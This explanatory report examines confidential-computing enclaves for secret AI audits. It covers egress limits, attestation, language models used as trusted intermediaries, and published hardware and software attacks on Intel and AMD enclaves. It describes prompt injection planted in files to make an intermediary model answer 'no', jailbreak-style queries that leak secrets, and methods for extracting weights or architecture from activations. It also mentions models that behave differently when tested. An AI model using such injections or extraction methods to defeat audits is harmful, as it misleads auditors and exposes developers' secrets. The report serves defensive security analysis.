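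Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode. GLM-5.1 is at least nine times the maximum possible size of the model in the Gemini pilots. Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute that records and changes activations in models running on the popular program vLLM, and also demonstrated the access controls in its design.

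With the tool attached, confidential mode slowed the model by about a third. McCann-Sayles and Verma give a range of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, but their table shows 33.4% for that model and 38.3% for another one, which they do not name. The table gives running times only for the unnamed model:

| Set-up | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM as normal | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
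| vLLM sending instructions one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| The same, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool itself adds very little overhead. Most of the slowdown comes from turning off vLLM's replay of a recorded sequence of GPU instructions, because the tool's code cannot run during replay. Replay is the shortcut that Asad and Grunseid found so effective in confidential mode.

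The percentages leave out the cost of turning off the replay. Compared with an ordinary unprotected run, the protected run with the tool took almost five times as long:

2.168 / 0.445 ≈ 4.9

A ten-hour test would therefore take about two days, which is tolerable for an audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better version of the tool could keep the replay for layers the auditor isn't examining.

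The trial shows that existing interpretability software can run on a large model inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it does not show that the arrangement can protect a secret model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to extract the weights through the permitted outputs and no findings about the model's behaviour. The NVLink connections between the eight H200s were also unencrypted.

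The tool also limits what an auditor can examine. *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' description of the tool, says that it works only on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. An auditor who wants to see the separate steps within a layer would need to extend the tool. It handles large models more easily than the enclave does. In tests on ordinary hardware, it worked with a trillion-parameter model spread over four machines, which is still difficult in confidential mode.

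### Working out an egress budget

The developer can limit how much data leaves the enclave. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each:

100,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 200 GB

Now suppose the auditor runs 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, a million tokens in total, and each layer produces 8,192 activations per token, also at 2 bytes each. The size of the results depends on what the auditor takes out:

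| What leaves the enclave | Size | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit score per prompt | 4 kB | 0.000002% |
| One 32-bit score per token | 4 MB | 0.002% |
| All activations from one layer | 16.4 GB | 8.2% |
| All activations from 80 layers | 1,311 GB | 655% |

With a limit of 4 kB of output per day, an auditor who filled every score with weight data would need 50 million days, or about 137,000 years, to copy the model. The auditor could not speed this up, because 4 kB of output cannot hold more than 4 kB of weights.

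Raw activations, however, take up 16.4 GB per run, enough for a thief to copy the model in 13 runs. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would sacrifice some quality but reduce the model to 50 GB, which a thief could copy in four runs. The limit therefore has to apply to the total over all runs, and to all auditors together if they might cooperate. It should also be much smaller than a compressed copy of the model, or than any part that is valuable by itself.

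This calculation assumes that the auditor's code can read the weights and disguise them as results. An interface that never gives the code direct access to the weights makes that much harder, but genuine activations can also reveal weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of inputs, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce a list of outputs, y = Wx. If the table has 8,192 rows and columns, then 8,192 independent pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to calculate it:

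W = YX⁻¹

The columns of X and Y contain the inputs and outputs. The pairs needed to calculate one table take up about 268 MB, so a 16.4 GB release could hold enough for about 60 tables, or 4% of the model. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact. Steering could make the calculation easier, because it gives the auditor some control over x.

A developer can make the weights harder to recover by never releasing both the input and the output of a single multiplication. Restricting a tool to the residual stream limits researchers, but it helps protect the weights in this way, because several steps, some of them not simple multiplications, lie between one reading and the next.

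### Secrets that fit inside a small budget

A size limit protects against copying all the weights because they are large, but many other secrets are small. The number of layers fits in one byte. A system prompt of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kB, or less when compressed. Revealing whether the developer has used a certain training method takes only one bit.

Research on model extraction has shown that outsiders can learn details of a model's architecture and weights even from ordinary outputs. For example, a model might score each of 100,000 possible next tokens by multiplying 8,192 activations by a table of weights, which is its final layer. At most 8,192 of the resulting lists of scores can be linearly independent, however many an outsider collects. By collecting somewhat more than that and counting the independent ones, the outsider learns the model's width, which many developers keep secret.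 Published attacks have used this structure to recover the width of commercial models through their APIs, and even most of the information in the final layer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* cites work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) on this risk.

An outsider can also train another model to imitate the answers. A million tokens of text is about 4 MB, roughly 1/50,000 the size of the model in the example. That is far too little to reproduce all of the model's abilities, but it may be enough to imitate how the model handles one kind of task.

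The developer therefore has to control what the results contain as well as their size. Rounding each score to a percentage with one decimal place leaves 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information, so 1,000 scores can hold at most about 1.25 kB instead of 4 kB. If the auditor receives only the average, the limit falls to 10 bits. Trask and colleagues' general design sends the auditor only aggregate results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* also discusses limits on the number and speed of queries, which slow down an attacker and give the developer time to notice.

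None of this stops an auditor from learning one fact that fits in 10 bits. To prevent that, someone has to read the release function and judge whether its result could depend on anything other than the property under test.

### What does the auditor lose?

Tighter rules also make it harder for the auditor to check its own work. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 prompts and is told only that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases. The auditor can't tell from that figure whether the finding is real or the measurement is faulty, so it would want to see which 65 prompts these were. If they all contain multiple-choice questions, the method may be detecting the format rather than awareness of being tested.

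An auditor also cannot discover something it did not think to measure. A score for evaluation awareness won't show that the model has a hidden habit of favouring one company's products. Researchers usually find such things by looking through raw material, which the egress rules withhold.

An auditor can develop its method on an open-weight model, where it can inspect everything, and then run the finished version on the secret model. It would have to recalculate the directions, because different models represent the same idea with different numbers, but its code could do that inside the enclave. Testing on an open model first helps the auditor fix mistakes in the method, but helps less with surprises unique to the secret model.

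Another option is to put the investigator in the enclave too. *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing a trusted intermediary with a language model that both parties trust. The model could examine any amount of secret material and release only a short verdict. The main weakness is that the model may be unreliable. The developer could plant text that misleads it, and outsiders could not check its reasoning if the evidence stayed secret.

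Even a short verdict can leak information. In the discussion of *Auditor in a box*, one commenter imagines an auditor instructing the model to report a false violation if the developer uses a certain training technique. The developer could later show that the report was false, but the auditor would have learned that it uses the technique. The commenter thinks a leak of a few bits may be acceptable, and suggests using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing only findings reported by a majority of them, so that at least three auditors would have to collude.

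The strictness of the limit should depend on the audit's purpose. A routine check of a known property needs only a few numbers, and a developer has little reason to release more. An investigation into whether an unreleased model is deceiving its testers needs far more. In such cases, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects secure infrastructure to allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place.

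A workable compromise would be to start with a small budget and set conditions for increasing it. If the model showed signs of evaluation awareness on more than 5% of the prompts, for example, the auditor could see the score for every prompt, and two named researchers could examine the activations for the suspicious prompts inside the enclave. The parties have to agree on these conditions before the test begins, because a developer that decides case by case could refuse to release exactly the results that would embarrass it.

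## What does a hardware guarantee say about software that was trained?

The rules that limit what leaves an enclave are ordinary code, so the developer and the auditor can both read them before a test begins. Nobody can read a model this way. The enclave's signed report can contain hashes of both the code and the model, but an auditor can conclude much more from the hash of the code.

The program that determines which of two millionaires is richer needs perhaps twenty lines. Anyone who reads them knows what it will output for any two fortunes, including pairs nobody has entered. If the reader's own build has the same hash as the program in the enclave, the machine is running the program they understood. Reviewers do miss bugs in long programs, but reading at least covers inputs nobody has tested.

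The developer of a model with 100 billion parameters adjusted those numbers until the model's answers scored well in training, and wrote no code that decides when the model will explain how to grow a pathogen. Interpretability researchers can find some patterns in the activations, but they cannot yet work out from the weights how a large model will behave in general. A hash of the weights identifies the file, but even the developer knows mainly from tests how the model behaves.

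### Identity and behaviour

Critics of attestation conclude that it proves which model ran, and that it ran unaltered, but not that the model is safe. If a developer loaded a dangerous model into an enclave, every signature would still be valid. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same distinction for software in general. With ordinary code, however, a user can at least read the source or rely on someone who has.

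Even proof of identity depends on how the developer calculates the hash. Gloria Z warns that a poor scheme could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. For example, a developer might try to hide the model's architecture by leaving the order of the layers out of the calculation. Rearranging the layers would then change what the model computes without changing its hash.

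Defenders of attestation reply that identifying the exact model makes test results transferable. A developer can change which model a product name refers to, but a hash ties a score to a specific model file, so results from different auditors can be combined. If the AI Security Institute tests a model on biology, AVERI tests it on self-harm, and a university finds a way around its safeguards, all three findings apply to every machine running that file. Schnabl and colleagues use this property to connect an audit to the model that customers use. A batch number similarly connects a box of medicine in the pharmacy to the batch that the laboratory tested, although it does not show that the drug works.

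Both sides are right, because the critics are describing what attestation proves by itself and the defenders what it adds to a test. An attested score is still no better than the test behind it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 secret questions and none of the answers is harmful. The highest failure rate, *p*, that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level comes from

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

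A service that handles ten million requests a day could therefore still give 30,000 harmful answers a day. Even that limit holds only if users' requests resemble the test questions. The test would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and an enclave does not prevent this.

### A secret test can still be a bad test

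Keeping the questions secret protects a score from contamination, but the questions may still measure the wrong thing. Five hundred multiple-choice questions about virology might show that a model knows the vocabulary, but would not show whether it could help someone fix a failing experiment, which may be what the auditor needs to know.

Secrecy can make mistakes in an answer key last longer. If the key is wrong for 25 of the 500 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The enclave would still hash the faulty key, apply it exactly, and sign the result. Researchers would eventually notice the errors in a public test and publish corrections, but only a few people ever see the key to a secret one.

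An auditor can reduce this risk without publishing the questions it still uses. It can publish its scoring rules, a description of how experts wrote the questions, and some questions it no longer uses. It can also ask a second auditor, under the same confidentiality terms, to answer a sample independently and compare the results with the answer key.

### Replacing the intermediary with a model

So far, the model has been the system being tested. Some researchers also want to use a trained model as a neutral party that receives both sides' secrets and reports only the answer they agreed it could share.

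Suppose the institute suspects that its secret questions have leaked into a developer's training data. The institute will not show its questions, and the developer will not show its data. An ordinary program in an enclave could search for exact copies, but it would miss reworded questions, because finding those requires judging what they mean.

The parties could give the job to a neutral intermediary, such as the trusted host that *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, describes as one way to run a test. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using a model as the intermediary, an arrangement it calls a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

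The parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. For the leak, the prompt could be "Does any of these passages contain the same question in other words?", and the only permitted outputs would be "yes" and "no". Cryptographers can already compute some functions on private inputs securely:

y = F(x₁, x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two parties' secrets, and F has to be an exact procedure. Nobody has an exact procedure for "the same question in other words". The proposal replaces F with a model, M, that the parties expect to give acceptable answers:

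y = M(prompt, x₁, x₂)

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one run to the next. Fixed rules, which the parties can verify, must control what information goes in and comes out. And the model must be able to do the task and be trustworthy enough for everyone involved. As an example, they imagine a chip with the model built into its circuits. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the picture with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and erase its memory by cutting the power. The chip can answer only with a number from 1 to 10. These precautions serve the conditions on memory and information flow, but they don't help the parties judge whether the model's answer is correct.

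One suggested use is a regulator's check that a company stores passwords safely, in which the model reads the company's code and can answer only yes or no. In another, a public model reads code inside the enclave that the auditor has not inspected and reports whether it might copy the auditor's prompts. This would have helped in the 2026 Gemini pilot, where AVERI accepted that some of Google's code ran uninspected. Shumailov and colleagues call such a check a "soft guarantee" because the model could miss something.

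Their one experiment went badly. They generated a thousand small networks of connected points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two connected points had the same colour. Its accuracy was 35%. When it approved a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that approved every colouring would have been right about twice as often as the model. Its approvals would also have been only about ten percentage points less reliable than the model's.

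That model is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The choice of task is more instructive, because a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring perfectly, and Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often when it wrote such code. In the leak investigation, ordinary software should likewise find the exact copies and pick out similar passages, so that the model judges only the rewordings.

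### How often does such a model leak?

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version and attacked it. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The models had to answer questions about one party's document, name the categories shared by several parties' collections, and answer questions using a private database. The texts came from public datasets. A detection program marked names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers as secret, and the models were supposed to answer without revealing them.

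The attackers used two known techniques for writing hostile queries. In one, they tried a series of tricks, such as posing as a developer debugging the system. In the other, they put 24 or more examples of an assistant giving secrets away before the request. Without further defences, the models revealed a secret in 49% to 100% of their answers to these queries. The enclave's encryption still worked, but the secrets were in the answers it was supposed to release.

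Duddu and He then added two defences. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm pushes the model's activations towards a leak, and the model learns to withhold the secret anyway. After this training, another model, Qwen3-8B, reads every answer and rewrites any that seems to contain a secret. The table gives the range across the three models, with paraphrased secrets counted as leaks. The last column is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer.

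| Task | Leaks without defences | After training | With the monitor too | Accuracy without and with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% | 0.64–0.81 → 0.62–0.80 |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% | 0.68–0.78 → 0.64–0.69 |
| Questions to a database | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% | 0.64–0.69 → 0.62–0.67 |

The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases, although Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the category task. Training also made Gemma 2 leak more when attackers asked it to describe or spell out a secret instead of stating it. In the database task, its leak rate for these indirect queries rose from 67% to 89%, and only the monitor brought it down to 5%.

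Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, which is too generous for a setting where the other party can keep asking. If each hostile query has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 queries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The true rates could also be higher than the table suggests. Duddu and He acknowledge that they counted only the secrets that the detection program had marked. The judge used to detect paraphrased leaks was also Qwen3-8B, so a disguised secret that got past the monitor could easily have got past the judge. The count of word-for-word leaks, which also ended at 5% or less, does not have this weakness because it used simple text matching.

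In a separate check, the monitor caught 98% of leaks in the best case and 75% in the worst. Duddu and He report that queries designed to get past the model and the monitor together were ineffective after the adversarial training, but no outside team has tried to get past both.

The system signs each of the monitor's verdicts. The signature shows that this monitor checked this answer and found no secret in it, but not that the monitor was right. The intermediary therefore has the same gap between verifying which software ran and verifying that it behaves correctly. In a real audit, the parties would also have to list their secrets in advance. Software can recognise a phone number, but the developer might struggle to describe an unpublished training method precisely enough for a monitor to spot a paraphrase of it.

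Despite these weaknesses, the approach is fast enough to be practical, unlike its cryptographic rivals. The models answered a question about a document in 2 to 3 seconds. The monitor added about 9 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29. Duddu and He cite a cryptographic system that splits the computation between several parties and takes about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

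### Releasing one bit at a time

Free text gives a model many ways to reveal a secret, so *Auditor in a box* suggests releasing much less. Both parties sign a "Plan" that lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. An open model carries out the Plan in an enclave, and a filter written in ordinary code can restrict the result to a single bit, yes or no. Because both parties can read the filter, this limit holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. The parties then have to trust the model only to give the right answer, not to keep the secrets.

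One proposed use is for customers who insist on zero data retention. Developers dislike such terms because, without stored conversations, they can't detect misuse that spreads over many messages. Under the proposal, the developer keeps the conversations but encrypts them with a key that only the enclave holds, and the enclave runs only the kinds of search that the customer has agreed to. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short paper on the same idea, says that any change in scope needs new signatures from both parties and that the system never evaluates a query outside the agreed scope. The second claim is too strong if the model decides which queries are within scope, because a developer might word a search for political opinions so that the model accepts it as a search for extremist violence.

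The other use is a recurring audit. An evaluator examines the developer's data and code on site and works out which questions matter, such as whether the developer trains on the model's written reasoning. The evaluator turns each question into an automatic check that releases, for example, one bit a week, and returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

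*Auditor in a box* claims that this also shows nothing is happening elsewhere, because the evaluator has seen the whole system. That holds only for the day of the visit. A week later, the developer could start a second training run that the check does not cover, and the weekly answer would still be "no". The institute's search for its questions has the same weakness, since the developer could leave incriminating files out of the data it submits.

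The prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data. According to the post, no hostile counterparty has tested it.

### How a dishonest party could mislead the model

A cryptographic proof rests on mathematical assumptions and covers every input, including those an attacker has designed, whereas trust in a model rests on its record with the inputs people have tried. The parties have to assume that the model understands the task, that they both interpret the prompt the same way, that nobody trained the model to favour one side, and that it will not obey instructions hidden in the material it reads.

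An attacker would probably try the last of these first. In the leak investigation, the developer could use prompt injection, inserting text into its files that tells the model a passage has already passed inspection and the answer is "no". Because the model is open, the developer can test the text on its own copy until it works. The institute would see only a valid signature and the word "no".

Using a secret model would prevent anyone from rehearsing attacks on it, but then the parties could not examine it, and one of them might suspect whoever supplied it. Shumailov and colleagues note that open models make attacks easier to prepare, while running a closed model in an enclave makes full attestation impractical or impossible.

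*Auditor in a box* proposes choosing at random among several open models when the plan runs. An attacker would then have to defeat only the chosen model, not all of them as the post argues, so a trick that works on two models out of five would succeed 40% of the time. The parties could reduce those odds by running all five and investigating if any one of them answers "yes", though this would cause more false alarms. The post also suggests that each party place its own secret filter in front of the model. These filters could look for hidden instructions, and neither party could practise against the other's.

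The post describes an appeals process for false alarms. The accused party can correct a misleading detail in its data or propose another question whose answer would clear it. A public log lists the outcome of every appeal, so repeated attempts to find wording that gets past the model would look suspicious. But a party with a copy of the model can test wordings in private and submit only one that works. The log would then show one successful appeal, just as it would for an honest party. Missed violations are a worse problem, because nobody knows there is anything to appeal.

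### When is a model better than a person?

An enclave can erase everything after each run, whereas a human intermediary would remember both sides' secrets and might later take a job with a competitor. A model can also read a million conversations, and the parties can test an identical copy on hundreds of made-up cases before they agree to use it. If two rivals cannot find a person they both trust, an imperfect model may be the only intermediary available.

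People have the advantage over models when the evidence is incomplete or someone has a strong motive to deceive. An experienced investigator can ask why a folder is missing, demand to see another server, and explain the conclusion afterwards, none of which a model can do if its output is restricted to one bit. *Auditor in a box* notes that even a capable model may fail because it lacks context, such as how a company's scheduling software assigns work to its chips.

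A model is therefore a reasonable choice for narrow, repetitive questions where an occasional mistake does little harm and a person can look into anything it flags, such as the weekly check on training data. It is a poor choice for deciding whether to release another model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because wrongly judging that model safe even once could be disastrous, and the developer has a great deal to gain from that mistake. For that decision, the parties would do better to let a few vetted people examine the evidence inside the enclave, and to use a model only to search for passages they should read.

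## Can the hardware be trusted when an interested party holds it?

An enclave has to keep out whoever operates the machine, whether a program, a model or a vetted person examines the evidence inside. Trask and colleagues assume that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break this protection. An auditor that thinks such collusion is unlikely can send its questions.

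*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an enclave as a way to separate who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. If the developer also runs the machine, it has a motive to read the auditor's questions, and only the enclave prevents it from doing so. Since September 2025, researchers have shown several times that an operator can bypass this protection without the manufacturer's help.

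### Which protections remained in the Gemini pilot?

In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's role in the verification increases the trust placed in Google, but they do not work out how this affects their assumption about collusion. The table is an analysis of the published set-up, not one of their findings. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts.

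| How the prompts might reach Google | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| A logging or training system outside the enclave picks them up by accident | Encryption |
| An employee without access to the data centre looks for them | Encryption and Google's internal controls |
| A technician attaches equipment to the server | Google's own physical security |
| Google's management decides to read them | Contracts, reputation and the risk that an employee would speak out |

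Google's management could have obtained the prompts without attacking the chip, because Google's own service signed the attestation result and could have signed one for a machine with no protection. If AVERI had asked Intel to verify the processor, as Confidential Space now allows, Google would have needed a forged Intel report to do this.

Protection from accidents and curious employees may be enough for a commercial safety benchmark. A government that wants to hide questions about biological weapons from the developer also needs protection from the technician and the management.

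### What can someone do with access to the server?

In four attacks published since September 2025, researchers placed an interposer between the processor and a memory module. An interposer is a small circuit board that can observe or disturb the signals passing between the two.

The attacks exploit a trade-off between security and capacity in the memory encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers could protect 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method that always encrypts a given value at a given location in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out what some of them mean.

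Server enclaves also do not check that data in memory are current. DDRop, the newest of the four attacks, stops some new data from reaching the memory. The processor then continues with the old data, which decrypt normally (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*).

The table below also draws on KU Leuven's account of Battering RAM, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. SGX is Intel's older type of enclave, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of memory.

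| Attack | Chips | Access and cost of parts | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard; under €50 | Secrets from protected memory | Advisories from both; Intel calls it out of scope |
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Access to the memory; up to $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Intel calls it out of scope |
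| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Access to the memory and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD enclave | Both call it out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software; $159 | Forged attestation and control of enclaves on Intel TDX; more limited effects on AMD | Both call it out of scope |

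Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. These are the generations that offer TDX, so the type of processor in the Gemini pilot is among them.

The attack equipment has become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 and built their own setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. De Meulemeester and colleagues' figure of $159 excludes development and assembly, but they have published their designs. Earlier boards for DDR5 needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory, which someone might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

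All four are laboratory demonstrations by specialists, but the price of the parts would not deter anyone who wanted the weights of a leading model. TEE.fail had already shown that it is too strong to say, as Trask and colleagues do, that a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover readable data.

### Why is a stolen attestation key worse than a stolen secret?

If an attacker reads a set of questions out of an enclave, the auditor loses that set but can write new ones, and other auditors' questions remain safe. An attacker who obtains an attestation key can sign a report about an enclave that does not exist.

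Suppose the AI Security Institute asks for such a report. The attacker can include the institute's nonce, the expected measurements, a statement that debugging is off, and a public key of its own. The report passes every check on the processor, because all of them rely on the signature. The institute then encrypts its biology questions with that key and sends them to an ordinary computer.

A developer's key broker would release the weights to the same false enclave. The attacker could also sign an invented score as the result of an audit that never took place. Even genuine older reports would become doubtful unless a transparency log had recorded them before the theft.

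Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that had every security update and were rated as fully trusted by Intel's system. They could then use the keys to sign reports for software running without any protection. DDRop achieves a similar result without stealing a key, because the genuine chip signs a false measurement.

One broken chip can endanger people who never use it, since a verifier normally accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right type. Imagine a chance of 1 in 100,000 that an attacker holds the key to any particular chip, with each leak independent of the others. If an auditor accepts *N* chips, the chance that an attacker holds at least one acceptable key is

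1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

For eight chips this is 0.008%, and for a million it is 99.995%. The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows how much an auditor gains by accepting only a few named chips.

### Do these attacks reach the GPU?

Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel attestation reports in TEE.fail, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without an enclave.

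The researchers did this without NVIDIA's signing key. They used a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else, and the verifier relied on the processor's enclave to link that GPU to the processor. Any attack that forges the processor's report could allow the same substitution, so an auditor cannot treat the GPU's signature as a second, independent guarantee.

The interposers do not reach the H100's own memory, which NVIDIA mounts in the same package as the chip. But if the processor's enclave decrypts the weights and questions on their way to the GPU, that data can pass through main memory, where an interposer could intercept it.

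### What do the manufacturers promise?

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing, which describe the attackers a product should withstand, have always excluded physical attacks.

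The manufacturers are not breaking a promise, because they assume that the operator guards the building. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. An auditor whose questions go to the developer's data centre is in the same position.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims only to limit the operator's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". Whether an enclave meets that standard depends on how valuable its contents are. The RAND report requires protection against physical attacks, which TDX and SEV-SNP do not provide, according to their manufacturers.

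A remedy will need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* describes Intel's plans to give TDX protected connections to other devices, better attestation and quantum-resistant encryption. Intel has given no dates for these additions, and none of them would check for outdated memory.

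### Attacks that need only software

Manufacturers do promise to keep out an operator who attacks through software, and in 2026 researchers broke AMD's version of that promise repeatedly.

| Attack | AMD chips | What the attacker must control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | The host server | Runs code inside the enclave and steals secrets |
| Fabricked (April) | Zen 5, with updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | The hypervisor and start-up firmware | Reads and changes memory; forges attestation |
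| BadFuse (May) | Zen 3 server chips, known as Milan | The hypervisor and start-up firmware | Extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |
| Mior (November) | EPYC server chips | The hypervisor and start-up firmware | Reads and changes memory; forges attestation |
| Skyfall (November) | EPYC server chips | The hypervisor | Reads secrets |

A cloud operator controls all of these components. AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, although the attack can recover a private key from inside an enclave. AMD had released microcode updates for its main server chips before the attack became public, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

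Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the Fabricked attack worked every time and that AMD issued firmware updates. The attack exploited a flaw in how the processor routes data between its parts. Months later, *Mior* (2026) described another attack through the same routing system. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) says that researchers demonstrated both November attacks, Mior and Skyfall, in laboratory tests.

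This list is more relevant to the 2024 trial, which used an AMD processor, than to the Gemini pilot, which used an Intel one. It does not show that Intel processors are safe from software attacks. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk includes two 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX.

### What leaks when the encryption works?

Some attacks leave the encryption intact and use side channels, which leak information through timing, power use, memory traffic or message sizes instead of the intended output. For example, a host could infer from answer times how a safety test is going.

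*SKYFALL* describes an attack that uses traces an enclave leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The processor uses short codes to predict where in the cache it will find an item. Two addresses can share a code, and a hostile program can use the overlap to obtain data it should not have access to. The same weakness exposed parts of AMD's own protected software.

Encrypted memory can also be a side channel, because an observer can see which values change and which repeat. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack in the Unmitigated Risk timeline, extracted model weights this way. AMD's newer chips hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail bypassed this by observing the memory connection directly.

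A model that spans many GPUs creates more traffic to observe. The participants in the 2024 trial warned about its timing, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the connections between GPUs outside the scope of their guide. A simple calculation suggests what an observer could learn even if all the traffic were encrypted. In a common arrangement, the GPUs share the work of every layer and exchange results twice per layer. A model with 80 layers then produces

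2 × 80 = 160 exchanges per token

An observer can estimate the number of layers by counting the bursts of traffic. The observer can also estimate the model's width from the amount of data, since 8,192 activations at 2 bytes each take up 16,384 bytes. Developers often keep both numbers secret.

A developer that hosts the test could also learn the subjects of the auditor's questions. If the model's expert sub-networks are on different GPUs, the pattern of traffic between them could depend on a question's subject, and the developer could compare that pattern with those from its own questions.

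Sending dummy messages would hide the pattern, but if each token needs 8 of 64 GPUs, sending equal amounts of data to all 64 would multiply this traffic by eight. Nobody in the double-blind trials has measured these leaks. They matter most when a model is spread over several machines, because the operator can watch an ordinary network far more easily than the connections inside a server.

### Can auditors reject vulnerable chips?

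Auditors can respond to these attacks by raising the firmware floor, the minimum version they accept. This works well after the manufacturer has fixed a flaw, as AMD did with Fabricked.

A floor is only useful if the chip cannot misreport its version. AMD derives a different signing key for each version from a chain of secret seeds:

s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ)

H is a hash function, and firmware version *v* receives the seed sᵥ. Newer firmware can calculate the seeds of older versions, but older firmware cannot reverse the hash to calculate newer ones. The scheme depends on the root seed at the top of the chain.

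In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that root seed from a Milan processor using only software. An attacker who has the seed can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including one that AMD has not yet written. Trask and colleagues' argument that an operator cannot pass off old firmware as new therefore fails for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An auditor should refuse these chips, since raising the minimum firmware version would not help.

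The manufacturer can also revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only if it knows which key was stolen. KU Leuven says an attack like Battering RAM can leave no trace. With DDRop the key never leaves the chip, so there is no stolen key to revoke. Intel and AMD could withdraw trust from every affected processor, but TEE.fail affected nearly all the server enclaves on sale at the time.

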